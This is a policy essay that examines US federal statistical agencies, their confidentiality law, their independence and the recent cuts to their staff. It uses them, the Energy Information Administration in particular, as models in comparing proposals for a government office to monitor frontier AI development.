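# Statistical Agencies as Models for a Government AI Monitoring Office

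## What a government statistics agency is

A statistical agency is a government body that mainly produces statistics and whose staff work apart from the officials who make policy and enforce the law. In the United States such agencies count the population, publish the monthly unemployment and inflation figures, and track how much oil and electricity the country uses. Investors, businesses and legislators on opposite sides of an argument rely on the same numbers, and they can do so only as long as they believe nobody has tampered with the figures.

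Some policy writers want governments to measure artificial intelligence in the same way. They propose an AI monitoring office, a public body that would collect, analyse and publish data on the development, use and effects of AI, but would not regulate it. They propose this because AI companies hold most of the relevant data. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable models) knows how many chips it ran and for how long, how its models did in internal tests, and how many people use them and for what. Outsiders have to estimate these things from chip sales, electricity demand and whatever the companies choose to announce. Surveys of users fill part of the gap, and the Census Bureau already asks businesses whether they use AI. But users can't report how much computing power went into a model.

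### Statistics, regulation, testing and policy analysis

If the government wants to know how much compute, or computing power, AI companies use, what it learns will depend on which kind of office asks them.

A statistical agency would send the same questions to every company in a defined group, promise to keep each answer secret, and publish the total of the answers. Readers would learn the companies' combined compute use for the last quarter and whether it was higher than the quarter before, but nothing about any single company. A company would face no consequences for reporting a large figure.

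A regulator questions companies one at a time because the answer has consequences for the company. If the company is above a legal threshold, it might need a licence or have to file a safety report. Its lawyers would review the reply before it was sent, and the company would have a strong incentive to count in whatever way kept it below the threshold.

Engineers at a testing laboratory, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, could run a model on known hardware and measure how much computation a given task takes, without having to ask anyone. The result would be a precise figure for one system under set conditions, but it would not show how many such systems are running across the country.

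Policy analysts work from what other people have collected. The Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* (2025) is a typical example of their work. Written by staff who work only for Congress, this short briefing explains a federal rule and lists points members might want to look into. An analyst given the compute question would compare the published estimates and set out the options, but would have little to go on if nobody had collected any figures.

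These jobs conflict when one office does them all. A company that expects a regulator to see its answers will answer less freely, and the statistics will be less reliable. Federal law therefore defines statistical work narrowly. According to the Office of Management and Budget's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units* (2024), a "statistical purpose" means describing or analysing groups without identifying the people or organisations in them. A published ranking of named AI developers by compute would not meet that definition, however carefully it was calculated. This matters for an AI monitoring office because much of what people want to know about frontier AI concerns individual companies.

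### The American system

Many countries have a single national statistical office, but the United States divides the work among many agencies. Its system began with the first census in 1790, added tax, farm, school and labour statistics in the nineteenth century, and expanded to energy, health and transport in the twentieth. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, now recognises 16 statistical agencies and units. Each is part of a larger body, usually a cabinet department. About 100 smaller statistical programmes elsewhere in government lack that recognition.

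*2026 Midyear Update*, a report for the American Statistical Association (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026), treats 13 of the 16 as the principal agencies. The table lists them and shows how much their staff changed between fiscal years 2024 and 2026. The staff figures come from several kinds of record, so small differences between agencies mean little.

| Agency | Parent body | Change in staff |
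| --- | --- | --- |
| Bureau of Economic Analysis | Commerce | −21% |
| Census Bureau | Commerce | −19% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) | Labor | −20% |
| Energy Information Administration (EIA) | Energy | −34% |
| Bureau of Justice Statistics | Justice | −14% |
| Bureau of Transportation Statistics | Transportation | −36% |
| Economic Research Service | Agriculture | −33% |
| National Agricultural Statistics Service | Agriculture | −40% |
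| National Center for Education Statistics | Education | −88% |
| National Center for Health Statistics | Health and Human Services | −18% |
| National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics | National Science Foundation | no public figure |
| Office of Research, Evaluation, and Statistics (since restructured) | Social Security Administration | −69% |
| Statistics of Income | Treasury | no public figure |

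The chief statistician of the United States, an official inside OMB, coordinates the statistical agencies. The chief statistician's office sets common standards, assesses the agencies' budgets, approves their surveys and chairs a council of their heads. According to the American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025), the office has minimal resources for projects across the system, while each agency seeks its own funds through a separate appropriations bill.

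The coordinator is not independent of politics either. In late 2025, the chief statistician and the Census director were both political appointees who already had other full-time jobs (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Asked about politicisation, the chief statistician, Mark Calabria, said, "Everything in government is embedded in politics and is embedded in accountability" (Nextgov, *Federal statistical system needs help to meet its 'basic mission'*, 2025). A year later, the acting Census director still held a second post in the Commerce Department, according to *Trump appointees push out longtime Census Bureau leader* (Schneider, 2026).

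Spreading statistical agencies across departments protects them somewhat, because each department can change the rules only for its own agencies. When the Commerce Department rewrote its scientific integrity policy in August 2026, the change applied to the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis but not to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), as the economist Justin Wolfers pointed out in *The Sentence That Used to Protect American Statistics* (2026). But the administration has proposed moving BLS to Commerce, which would remove that protection. Anyone designing an AI monitoring office would also have to choose which department to put it in.

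### The rules they share

The main promise to respondents (the people, firms and facilities that answer surveys) comes from the Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act (CIPSEA). Congress passed it in 2002 after finding that declining trust in confidentiality pledges was making statistics less accurate and complete, and renewed it in the Evidence Act of 2018. An agency that collects data under a CIPSEA pledge may use them only for statistical purposes. An employee or contractor who wilfully discloses a respondent's data commits a felony and faces up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both.

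The barrier also applies to the rest of the government. Even the head of the parent department may not look at the confidential data unless the head of the statistical agency formally designates them as an agent. The agency must log who opens the data and when. After any unauthorised access, the agency and the parent department have 30 days to report to the chief statistician on what they have done about it.

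For a frontier developer, whose training compute and customer numbers are trade secrets, this is about the strongest assurance the federal government can give. But the agency could not pass a company's confidential answer to a regulator for enforcement, even if the answer suggested something alarming. The agency must also withhold any figure from which a reader could work out one respondent's data. This practice, called suppression, is needed more often when there are fewer companies.

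CIPSEA governs what happens to an answer. The Paperwork Reduction Act of 1995 governs the asking. It applies whenever a federal agency puts the same questions to ten or more people or firms within twelve months, and it works in steps:

1. The agency drafts the questions, estimates how many hours respondents will spend on them, and publishes a notice that gives the public 60 days to comment.
2. It considers the comments, sends the survey to OMB and publishes another notice, which opens a further 30 days for comment.
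3. OMB has 60 days from receiving the survey to approve it, reject it or demand changes, and must leave those 30 days for comment before it decides.
4. An approved survey carries a control number that lasts at most three years, after which the agency has to apply again.

The waiting periods therefore add up to at least three months, or four if OMB takes all its time, not counting drafting and revision. A question about AI could be out of date by the time the first company reads it. Agencies can use a faster process in emergencies, such as a likely public harm or an unforeseen event, but a survey approved that way can run for no more than 180 days. If an agency skips approval, its form will lack a valid control number, and nobody may punish a respondent for ignoring it, even if the law otherwise requires an answer.

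An office interested in only five or six frontier developers would probably not escape the act through the threshold of ten. OMB's regulations presume that a survey of all or most of an industry reaches ten or more respondents, so the office would have to rebut that presumption. The act also gives the White House a say over an agency's questions, even if the agency is free to publish the answers.

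Fixed release dates are a simpler safeguard. Before each calendar year begins, a recognised agency must publish the dates on which its regular statistics will appear. It may move a date only for special and unforeseen reasons, which it must explain publicly. Everyone gets the figures at the same time, with limited exceptions, and officials in the parent department may not comment on them before release. A fixed date helps people notice when figures don't appear. Wolfers gives the example of Brazil during the Covid pandemic, where the government made the data less visible without having to falsify it, by delaying the daily figures until after the evening news and then removing cumulative deaths from public view.

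These release rules are now part of a broader regulation that OMB issued in October 2024, which statisticians call the Trust Regulation. It took effect on 10 December 2024 and spells out four duties from the Evidence Act: to produce relevant and timely statistics, to be accurate, to be objective, and to protect respondents' confidentiality. The regulation is also the most detailed American statement of professional autonomy, and much of its practical effect is on parent departments. A department must let its statistical agency choose its own methods, publish without clearance from outside officials, control access to its own data, and answer questions about its own budget needs.

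The rule still appears to be in force, as it was at the end of August 2026 according to NPR's *Trump officials cut political interference ban after unusual Census Bureau report* (2026), and no repeal is known since then. It is less clear how much the rule restrains a determined department. On 4 June 2026 the Commerce Department barred its two statistical agencies from adding random noise to disguise respondents' data, though they may still suppress figures or make them coarser. Five groups of data users warned in PAA's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) that the result would be less privacy, less usable data, or both. Pierson and colleagues note that the order seems to directly undercut the Trust Regulation, which leaves such decisions to the statistical agency.

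Commerce went further in August, when it rewrote its scientific integrity policy. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Scientific Integrity* (2026) still opens with a commitment to public trust, but it no longer bans suppressing, delaying or altering findings for political purposes. The new text took effect the day after the Census Bureau released an unsigned report on voting by noncitizens. Wolfers's conclusion that political suppression of Commerce's statistics is now legal seems too strong, because a department's internal policy does not cancel a federal regulation, and the U.S. Code's *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency* separately requires the head of every agency to support the statistical agencies in their duties.

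The Trust Regulation gives the job of enforcing those duties to each department's inspector general, an internal watchdog, who reviews compliance and reports to the department, the chief statistician and Congress. The chief statistician then posts the recommendations and follows them up. The first regular reviews may not begin before 10 December 2026. The compliance section also calls for standards for remedial action against statistical agencies that persistently break the rule, but it has no equivalent for parent departments that do so.

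### Independence, compulsion, quality and funding

People who call a statistical agency "strong" may mean that it is legally independent, which limits what politicians may lawfully do to its methods and publications. They may mean that it can compel answers, so that a company cannot refuse a survey. They may also mean that its data are accurate, or that its funding is secure enough for it to have the money and staff to produce them next year.

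The National Center for Education Statistics shows that a government can reduce an agency's capacity to do its work without altering a statistic or changing the agency's legal status. The centre is a recognised statistical agency, fully covered by the Trust Regulation. In March 2025 the government dismissed all but three of its roughly 100 staff. Congress had appropriated $315 million for its statistics and assessments that year, but by the spring of 2026 the Education Department and OMB had agreed to spend only $154 million of it. By July the centre had 12 people, and 25 of the 74 studies and data tools that the American Statistical Association tracks there were inactive.

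A steady budget does not guarantee steady staffing. The Energy Information Administration has statutory power to demand answers from energy companies, and its 2026 budget fell by only about 2% after inflation, but it went from 371 full-time posts to 246 in two years. *Interference With and Weakening of Statistical Agencies Threaten Nation's Data*, a paper from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank critical of the administration, puts cuts across the federal government at more than 264,000 positions in 18 months. Legal independence also did not protect the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, whom President Trump fired in August 2025.

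Data quality can fall even when legal protections stay the same. In March 2026, 38% of farmers responded to the National Agricultural Statistics Service's survey of planting plans, down from 44% a year earlier. The chair of the service's statistics board blamed a loss of trust among farmers. The service plans to enlarge the sample for its June acreage survey by about 35%. A larger sample reduces random error, but it does not correct the bias that arises if farmers who refuse differ from those who answer. An AI monitoring office could not enlarge its sample because there are only a handful of frontier developers, and a single refusal could leave a substantial gap in its totals.

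## Proposals for a government office to monitor AI

*Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021) proposed that governments build a lasting capacity to measure what AI systems can do and how they affect society. Jess Whittlestone was then at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Jack Clark was already at Anthropic, now one of the frontier developers that such an office would need to monitor. Anthropic describes him as a co-founder and its Head of Public Benefit, and he leads the Anthropic Institute, through which the company reports what it learns about the effects of its technology.

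### The 2021 proposal

Whittlestone and Clark began with examples of AI that had spread before governments knew what to do about it, including face recognition, deepfakes (realistic fake videos made with AI), biased language software and recommendation systems that radicalised viewers. The technology behind them had been in development for well over a decade. Governments manage the economy with inflation figures and plan roads from traffic counts, but to learn about AI they mostly convened experts, which Whittlestone and Clark called too ad hoc and too slow. Better monitoring could use the papers, datasets and test scores that AI researchers constantly publish.

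The paper distinguishes measurement, which is gathering information that reduces a government's uncertainty, from monitoring, which is repeating a measurement so that officials notice changes. A government might measure, for instance, whether a face recognition system makes more mistakes with women than with men. In 2018 the Gender Shades project found that the performance of commercial vision systems from IBM, Microsoft and other companies varied by gender and skin type. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested more than a hundred face recognition systems the following year and also found significant disparities. These were occasional audits of products that companies frequently update. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to test continuously, which would show whether the gaps were closing.

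They would follow research in a similar way. Analysts could count papers in each field and track scores on standard tests such as ImageNet, which measures how well software recognises images. Researchers have also built harder versions of ImageNet, some using cartoons or sculptures instead of photographs. If scores rose on the original test but lagged on the harder ones, officials would learn that performance was improving faster than reliability. Analysts could also estimate from published papers how much compute went into a model. Language models tend to become more capable as developers use more compute, so the paper suggests that watching where large amounts are in use would give early warning of who was about to build a powerful system.

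Much of this work could go to universities, research institutes or companies under grants and contracts. The government would set the objectives and keep the core infrastructure, such as combined datasets and search tools. Whittlestone and Clark argue that this role would let officials fit the work to their own policy questions, give the public sector staff who understand the technology, and allow later projects to reuse the tools. Private indexes of AI progress already existed, but their makers lacked a government's access to data, and some depended on think tanks or companies that might not support them for long.

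The proposal's main limit, stated in a footnote, is that governments would study what is commercially available and would seek no more access to a company's information than an ordinary customer gets. The paper allows for confidential sharing between companies and governments about security threats, but it contains nothing like a mandatory survey. A customer can test a finished model but can't see figures that only the developer holds, and compute can be estimated from published papers only when companies publish the details. Clark's employer would have little trouble accepting an office of this kind. That doesn't show that commercial interest shaped the proposal, which may simply reflect what seemed achievable in 2021. But the limit on access makes the paper a poor guide to getting data from frontier developers.

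Whittlestone and Clark also warn that a government might create a "measurement body" with weak links to policymakers, and that its figures would then go unused. They propose avoiding this by starting with pilot projects that meet a clear policy need. Their examples include recording cases of harm from AI nationally, counting the AI systems in use in each sector, and tracking how much of the available talent, data and compute each organisation controls.

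This advice is in tension with the separation from policymakers that protects a statistical agency's credibility. An office can serve policy without taking orders from politicians, as BLS does when it publishes unemployment figures. But Whittlestone and Clark don't say who would stop a minister from dropping a measure that became embarrassing. They also suggest uses that a statistical agency would normally avoid, such as checking whether individual systems comply with regulation and ranking named products by fairness or energy efficiency. They leave the choice of institution open. A government could fund teams in existing agencies, set up a new team or department, or coordinate a network of outside groups. Whittlestone and Clark planned to consult policymakers before recommending anything more specific.

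### A small office to follow compute trends

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the Trump administration, came to a similar idea from the opposite side of politics. Its *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that a small office could have predicted the electricity shortages now holding back the AI industry. By 2020 researchers had described scaling laws, the regular relationship between the compute used to train a model and its performance. By 2022, in the institute's view, anyone extending the trend in compute could have seen how much power the industry would need. With a few years' notice, the government could have removed rules that slowed energy construction.

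The argument benefits from hindsight, because it relies on a trend that continued. It also supports a different kind of office from a statistical agency. The institute's evidence that the shortage was foreseeable is mostly published research, including work on trends in training compute by people associated with Epoch AI. The institute names Epoch AI, a private research group, as an example of the analysis it has in mind. If the figures were already public, the government mainly lacked people whose job was to read them and warn someone. A few analysts could have done that without conducting surveys.

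The institute wants Congress to create a "frontier analysis unit" within the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), rather than a free-standing office. CAISI is a part of NIST that tests AI models and works with developers under voluntary agreements. The unit would receive voluntary, confidential reports from American AI companies on where the technology and the competition were heading. It would also help intelligence agencies decide what to find out about AI projects in rival countries. Every quarter, it would send a report with a classified annex to cabinet secretaries, security officials and the leaders of certain congressional committees.

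The institute says CAISI has 20 to 30 full-time staff and has received only $30 million in total since its founding in 2024. The institute proposes a budget of $50–100 million a year, which would also have to pay for CAISI's other work. Under the plan, CAISI would write technical standards, lend experts to other agencies and act as a "front door" for companies that want the government's help, including with deregulation. An office meant to help American companies win a race would struggle to convince sceptics that its figures on those companies were neutral.

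The institute wants to protect CAISI from political interference, but mainly from future administrations. It asks Congress to write the centre into law and to bar it from diversity programmes. Nothing in the plan would stop the present Commerce Department from holding back a result. In August 2026 Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wrote to the commerce secretary about reports that CAISI, then without a permanent head, had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack*, 2026). Unlike a recognised statistical agency, CAISI has no calendar of release dates that would show when a finding was missing.

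### A national laboratory and a clearinghouse for audits

In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit policy group, proposes building the expertise outside the civil service, in a federally funded research and development centre. In this long-established arrangement, a government department pays for a laboratory and sets its objectives, while a university or non-profit runs it and employs the staff. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages, works this way.

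The AI laboratory would serve the Commerce Department. Its researchers would develop better ways of measuring AI models, look for security flaws in American and foreign systems, and advise on which models or chips might need export controls. They would mostly experiment on models others had already trained, which costs far less than training new ones. A prototype with dozens of researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, the federation points to the Software Engineering Institute, a similar centre with about 700 staff and an annual budget of about $130 million. Recent centres have taken around 18 months to set up after they were first announced.

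This proposal is for a testing laboratory, which would not do most of a statistical agency's work unless it also surveyed companies. The laboratory would still be useful to an AI monitoring office, which would need sound definitions and tests before it could collect comparable figures.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (September 2026) addresses a different weakness, which is that safety claims about AI rest on tests by the developers themselves or by outside evaluators they choose. An evaluator that wants more work therefore has a reason to be lenient. The proposed federal clearinghouse would set standards for auditors, accredit them and assign them to companies. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support the system but couldn't choose their auditor.

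The memo also explains why the government should oversee private auditors instead of having an independent agency do the audits. It argues that two Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less able to provide neutral technical oversight. *Loper Bright* told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. An AI monitoring office would face the same problem. Using private auditors would solve it only partly, because a political appointee could still influence the clearinghouse that accredits and assigns them.

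### Calls for a regulator

Proposals for an AI regulator are older. Axios' *How an AI agency could help government wrangle autonomous machines* (2018) reported that the advocacy group Public Knowledge had called for a federal AI authority that would work with existing regulators. *A Fair Artificial Intelligence Research & Regulation (FAIRR) Bureau* (Fleischmann and Greenberg, 2021) proposed a single independent agency to do both research and regulation.

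Khanna (2026), whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, went further in April, calling in *AI for the People* for a "robust federal agency" that would regulate AI as the government regulates nuclear energy and aviation. He wanted mandatory third-party checks of advanced models and said voluntary cooperation at CAISI was not enough. In September he was planning a bill that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed and would add criminal penalties, according to Stan (2026), in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. The administration prefers voluntary review. A June executive order invited frontier developers to submit models to the government up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners, according to Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

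A regulator of the kind Khanna wants could demand information that the America First Policy Institute's unit could only request, but companies would answer it as guardedly as they answer any regulator. *AI Model Registries* (2024) proposes an option between these two, a national register of AI models kept by the government, partly because officials currently depend on what developers volunteer. The paper presents the register as both a source of basic information and an enforcement tool, so companies would still have reason to treat their entries as legal documents.

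### An EIA or BLS for AI

No published proposal or congressional bill appears to call for a stand-alone AI version of the EIA or BLS. The closest proposals would assign questions about AI to the existing agencies.

*Information is Power* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, cites the EIA's origins in the 1970s in arguing that Congress should make data centres report their electricity use to the agency. Estimates of the electricity needed for one query to a language model range from 0.24 to 3 watt-hours, depending on the method. Grid operators who don't know how much electricity individual data centres use have to plan cautiously, which raises costs for consumers. The Federation of American Scientists has also proposed that the EIA help collect data on AI's energy use, with the Energy Department, NIST and the Environmental Protection Agency developing the metrics.

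A practical advantage of using the EIA is that it can already compel energy companies to answer its surveys and has staff who know how to run them. But electricity is only an indirect measure of AI. A data centre's annual consumption doesn't show how much electricity went into training new models, or what those models can do.

The proposal closest to the BLS model is a bill, listed in the American Action Forum's tracker, that would let AI providers voluntarily submit usage data for a public database. Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes adding AI measures to BLS's existing products.

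### How the proposals compare

The table compares Khanna's regulator with the three proposals whose main purpose is to measure or analyse AI. It leaves out the clearinghouse, which would organise other people's audits.

| | Whittlestone and Clark | America First Policy Institute | Federation of American Scientists' laboratory | Khanna's regulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Subject** | Capabilities, research, use and harms | AI progress, adoption and international competition | Performance and security of models | Safety of advanced models |
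| **Power over companies** | None; ordinary customer access | None; voluntary confidential reports | None specified | Mandatory third-party checks |
| **Location** | Open | CAISI, in the Commerce Department | Outside contractor working for Commerce | New federal agency |
| **Independence** | Government control; no protection from politicians specified | Protection in law for its mission, but not for individual findings | Separate management; Commerce sets the objectives | Not specified |
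| **Publication** | Public rankings suggested; no schedule | Quarterly report to officials; public release not specified | Freedom to publish; no required releases | Not specified |
| **Annual cost** | Not specified | $50–100 million for all of CAISI | A few tens of millions, or about $130 million at full size | Not specified |

The strongest federal surveys require answers and promise to use them only for statistics. None of the four proposals does both. The America First Policy Institute would protect what companies report but let them decide whether to report it. Khanna would require companies to cooperate, but for enforcement. The institute's approach may work with companies that want something from the government, since its "front door" would give them a reason to stay on good terms. But a developer could leave out worrying results, and readers of the quarterly report could not tell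 from it that anything was missing.

None of the proposals requires regular public releases on dates fixed in advance. In the America First Policy Institute's plan, the regular reader is a senior official, so an outside researcher or an opposition legislator might never see the figures behind a policy. The proposals' cost estimates are hard to compare because they cover whole institutions with several jobs. Nobody has estimated the cost of the narrower task of collecting data from AI companies and publishing the totals.

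### Objections and replies

One objection is that a new office would duplicate work already under way at CAISI, in the national laboratories and at private groups such as Epoch AI. The Federation of American Scientists had to answer this because federal rules allow a new research centre only where existing sources can't effectively meet the need. It replies that the Software Engineering Institute concentrates on defence, that Commerce's existing research centre works on cybersecurity, and that laboratories such as Los Alamos mainly use AI to speed up scientific discovery. This is fairly persuasive about the other laboratories but less so about CAISI, which already evaluates models and looks for security risks, and which would supervise the new laboratory. To justify a laboratory separate from CAISI, the federation mostly cites scale and freedom from civil service hiring rules. Whittlestone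 and Clark avoid much of the problem by allowing a minimal version, in which the government gives more money to teams already doing similar work.

Companies and legislators who oppose regulation may see monitoring as a first step towards it. Whittlestone and Clark give some support to this view, since they say better information would help governments regulate faster, and one of their pilot projects is meant to identify which companies policymakers will need to regulate. But they predict that laws will be worse if governments don't measure AI, because some release will catch officials by surprise and legislators will respond with hurried and imprecise rules. The America First Policy Institute adds that foresight can also help a government deregulate, and gives energy supply as an example.

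Both replies concern what legislators might do with general knowledge about the industry, so they wouldn't reassure a company worried that its own answers might reach an enforcement agency. CIPSEA's confidentiality pledge addresses that fear, but none of the proposals in the table includes it. Whittlestone and Clark need it less, because their office would collect little that companies regard as secret. The America First Policy Institute's unit would need it much more, but the plan relies on agreements between CAISI and individual companies. Khanna and others who want action against dangerous models would have reason to oppose the pledge, because it would keep even alarming answers confidential.

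The third objection is that the government lacks the expertise, and proponents largely agree. Salaries are capped at $195,200 on the main federal pay scale and $250,600 on the most senior one, while the America First Policy Institute puts median pay for software engineers in the AI industry above $500,000. The Federation of American Scientists says that new PhDs joining AI companies often receive twice the cap for most government workers, and senior researchers at least five times as much. Conflict-of-interest rules can also force recruits to sell their shares in technology companies.

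The proposals differ on how to find skilled staff. Whittlestone and Clark expect the work to build up expertise among staff over time, with outside experts filling the gaps. The federation would let its laboratory pay more than the civil service and attract researchers by letting them publish. It notes that some researchers already leave industry for universities at much lower salaries. The America First Policy Institute wants bonuses, special hiring powers and fixed-term fellowships. It also suggests a reserve, starting at the Pentagon, in which experts would work for the government for up to 130 days a year while keeping their private jobs. Such a reserve might suit a department trying to adopt AI, but an office holding several developers' trade secrets could hardly share them with people who still worked for one of those developers.

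The pay gap may matter less for a statistical office than for a testing laboratory. Staff who evaluate a frontier model need skills close to those of the people who built it. A survey of compute or customer numbers needs some engineers to write the definitions and spot implausible answers, but much of the remaining work is questionnaire design, checking and confidentiality protection. Federal statisticians already know how to do this work, though many have left since 2024.

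## The Energy Information Administration: origins, powers and independence

The Energy Information Administration (EIA) dates from a time when the US government depended on oil companies for its figures about oil. Federal officials had long collected data on other fuels and on electricity. They probably gathered the first significant figures on coal production during the 1830 census, and the Federal Power Commission began collecting electricity statistics in the 1930s. *The U.S. Energy Information Administration* (Lawson, Holt and Ratner, 2020), a history written for Congress, reports that a 1970 study found eight federal agencies collecting energy data. Agencies gathered what they needed for particular tasks, such as regulating electricity rates between states, and nobody was responsible for combining the results. In April 1973, six months before the oil embargo began, Henry Jackson, who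 chaired the Senate Interior Committee, warned that the government was making energy decisions on inadequate information.

### The oil embargo

In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and the United States sent Israel emergency aid. Arab oil exporters responded by stopping all exports to the United States and reducing supplies to its allies, which cut the world's supply of crude oil by about 7%. The average American price rose from $3.58 a barrel in 1972 to $9.07 in 1974, and drivers queued at petrol stations across the country.

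The government seriously considered rationing petrol, but officials had no reliable way to find out how much there was and where. Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), found that agencies published most energy data between a month and a year late.

The oil companies had better figures, but they reported to the government voluntarily. The official numbers were therefore incomplete, and they were also hard to believe, because a shortage raised the price of the companies' oil. Rumours spread that loaded tankers were waiting offshore, and officials had no figures of their own to check them against. Senator J. Glenn Beall told a hearing in February 1974 that citizens were asking whether there was a shortage at all. S. David Freeman, who ran an energy policy project at the Ford Foundation, said that people were afraid of "being taken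 for suckers". He pointed out that the government's only source for its estimates was an industry that was making plenty of money.

Some oil companies also wanted better energy statistics. An Exxon vice president testified that these statistics needed to be as credible as the official figures on employment and the cost of living. A Gulf Oil executive accepted compulsory reporting of operations and stocks, arguing that nothing else would fill the gaps in the petroleum data.

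### Three laws in four years

Congress first gave the job of collecting energy data to the Federal Energy Administration, which began work in June 1974. It could demand records and survey answers from energy companies. But it also developed and carried out energy policy, including emergency measures, and Congress soon worried about whether its figures were objective.

A 1976 law therefore moved the statisticians into a separate office within the agency. The office's director needed relevant professional experience and could publish technical reports without anyone's approval. In 1977 Congress created the Department of Energy, turned the office into the EIA, and passed the director's powers and protections to the EIA's head, the Administrator.

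In 1974, Congress combined energy data with energy policy, then separated them after two years. The America First Policy Institute's plan to put its analysis unit inside CAISI would repeat the 1974 arrangement.

### What the law gives the Administrator

The main provisions on the agency are in section 7135 of title 42 of the U.S. Code, *Energy Information Administration*. The President appoints the Administrator, subject to Senate confirmation. The Administrator must be "specially qualified to manage an energy information system" by professional background and experience. The law doesn't define the required background, so a president has a wide choice of candidates.

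Subsection (d) is the main guarantee of independence. The Administrator needs no approval from anyone else in the Department of Energy to collect or analyse information, and no approval from anyone else in the federal government for the substance of a statistical or forecasting report before publishing it. The energy secretary and the White House therefore have no right to approve figures before release.

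The narrower wording on data collection leaves EIA surveys subject to the Paperwork Reduction Act. The Administrator can ask oil companies a question even if the energy secretary objects, but not if the Office of Management and Budget does.

Subsection (e) requires an annual professional audit, but it no longer has any effect because the section it refers to has been repealed. That section, part of the 1976 law, set up a Professional Audit Review Team to examine the office's procedures and methods every year. Congress repealed it in 1995, in a law that abolished many reporting duties, and this removed the legal basis for GAO's yearly evaluations of the EIA.

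The U.S. Code's *Coordination by Director of energy information gathering activities of Federal agencies* and the sections that follow it now require the EIA to publish documentation of its methods with each statistical report or forecast, audit its own methods periodically, and make the results public. Outsiders can use the documentation to find mistakes, but the old audit guaranteed that someone would look for them every year. An AI monitoring office would need a compulsory outside audit more than the EIA does, because the office's methods would be new and few people outside the AI companies could tell whether an answer was plausible.

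The EIA can also use figures that other agencies hold. An agency may refuse only if a law expressly forbids sharing or if it decides that sharing would significantly impair its own work. After a refusal, the EIA must try to get the information from the original source or another suitable one, and must explain why it is asking. The EIA uses more than 60 sets of other organisations' administrative records, according to its *FY 2026 Congressional Justification* (2025), the agency's annual case for its budget. For example, it gets its weekly figures on petroleum exports from customs records.

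A less well-known provision, in the U.S. Code's *Administrative provisions*, requires a budget request to Congress to state any difference between the amount requested and what the head of the office thinks it needs. The rule originally applied to the Federal Energy Administration, and the 1977 law carried it over to the EIA. It would let Congress see when the White House had overruled the Administrator. The EIA chapters of the 2026 and 2027 budget requests contain no such statement, so legislators reading them can't tell whether the Administrator thought the money was enough.

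The laws of the 1970s allow company data to be shared widely within government. The Administrator must promptly give other offices in the Energy Department any information they decide they need, and must give a congressional committee any energy information it requests. Companies can ask the EIA to keep trade secrets from the public, but the U.S. Code still allows disclosure to the Attorney General, the Federal Trade Commission and certain other agencies when their duties require it. CIPSEA rules out such uses for data collected under its confidentiality pledge. A frontier AI developer would want to know which rules applied before answering a monitoring office's questions.

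### The power to compel answers

The EIA's enforcement powers go back to the Federal Energy Administration. They formally belong to the energy secretary, who must delegate them to the Administrator but may also keep the right to use them. Under the U.S. Code, they cover anyone who runs a business "engaged in any phase of energy supply or major energy consumption". Major energy consumers include data centres, which the EIA has begun to survey.

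The Administrator can order such a business to fill in a survey, by a set date and under oath if necessary. To check the answers, EIA staff may visit the premises, copy records, question people and measure the fuel in the tanks. This last power was a direct response to the rumours of 1974. If a company still refuses, the Administrator can issue a subpoena for documents or testimony. A federal court can then order the company to comply and punish further refusal as contempt.

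The fines are small enough for a large oil company or AI developer to pay easily. The statute sets a civil penalty of up to $2,500 for each violation and a fine of up to $5,000 for each wilful one, before any adjustment for inflation. An injunction is a more serious threat. The Administrator can ask the Attorney General to sue for one, but enforcement then depends on a member of the president's cabinet.

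Congress also required large energy companies to report their finances. The Administrator must designate "major energy-producing companies", and each of them must file a standard financial report at least once a year. The report covers revenues, profits, cash flow, investment and the costs of activities such as exploration and refining, in enough detail to compare companies and study competition between them. An AI version might require the largest developers to report spending on chips, electricity and training under common headings. This would need a new law, because the EIA's powers cover energy and closely related matters such as prices and capital investment, but probably not the amount of compute used to train a model.

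### What the law leaves exposed

In July 2024, the American Statistical Association, the statisticians' professional body, found that the EIA had the strongest legal protection of professional autonomy among the 13 principal statistical agencies. It rated the Energy Department's support for the agency as strong and the agency's budget as challenging. It reported identifying no threats or vulnerabilities.

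The assessment was right about the statute, but the statute mainly protects what the EIA does with its data. The Administrator has no fixed term and serves at the president's pleasure. The EIA is one of only three statistical agencies whose heads the president appoints with the Senate's consent. Joseph DeCarolis, the Administrator under President Biden, left when that administration ended. His successor, Tristan Abbey, did not take office until 25 September 2025, so an acting administrator ran the EIA throughout the staff cuts of spring 2025.

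Abbey worked on energy for the National Security Council in the first Trump administration and was later a paid fellow at a conservative think tank, according to ProPublica's *The Latest Trump and DOGE Casualty*. Earlier presidents typically chose academics or industry figures without a political record. At his confirmation hearing, Abbey promised to leave policy work behind and provide nonpartisan facts. The law does not bar someone with a political past from serving as Administrator, so senators had to decide how far to trust his promise.

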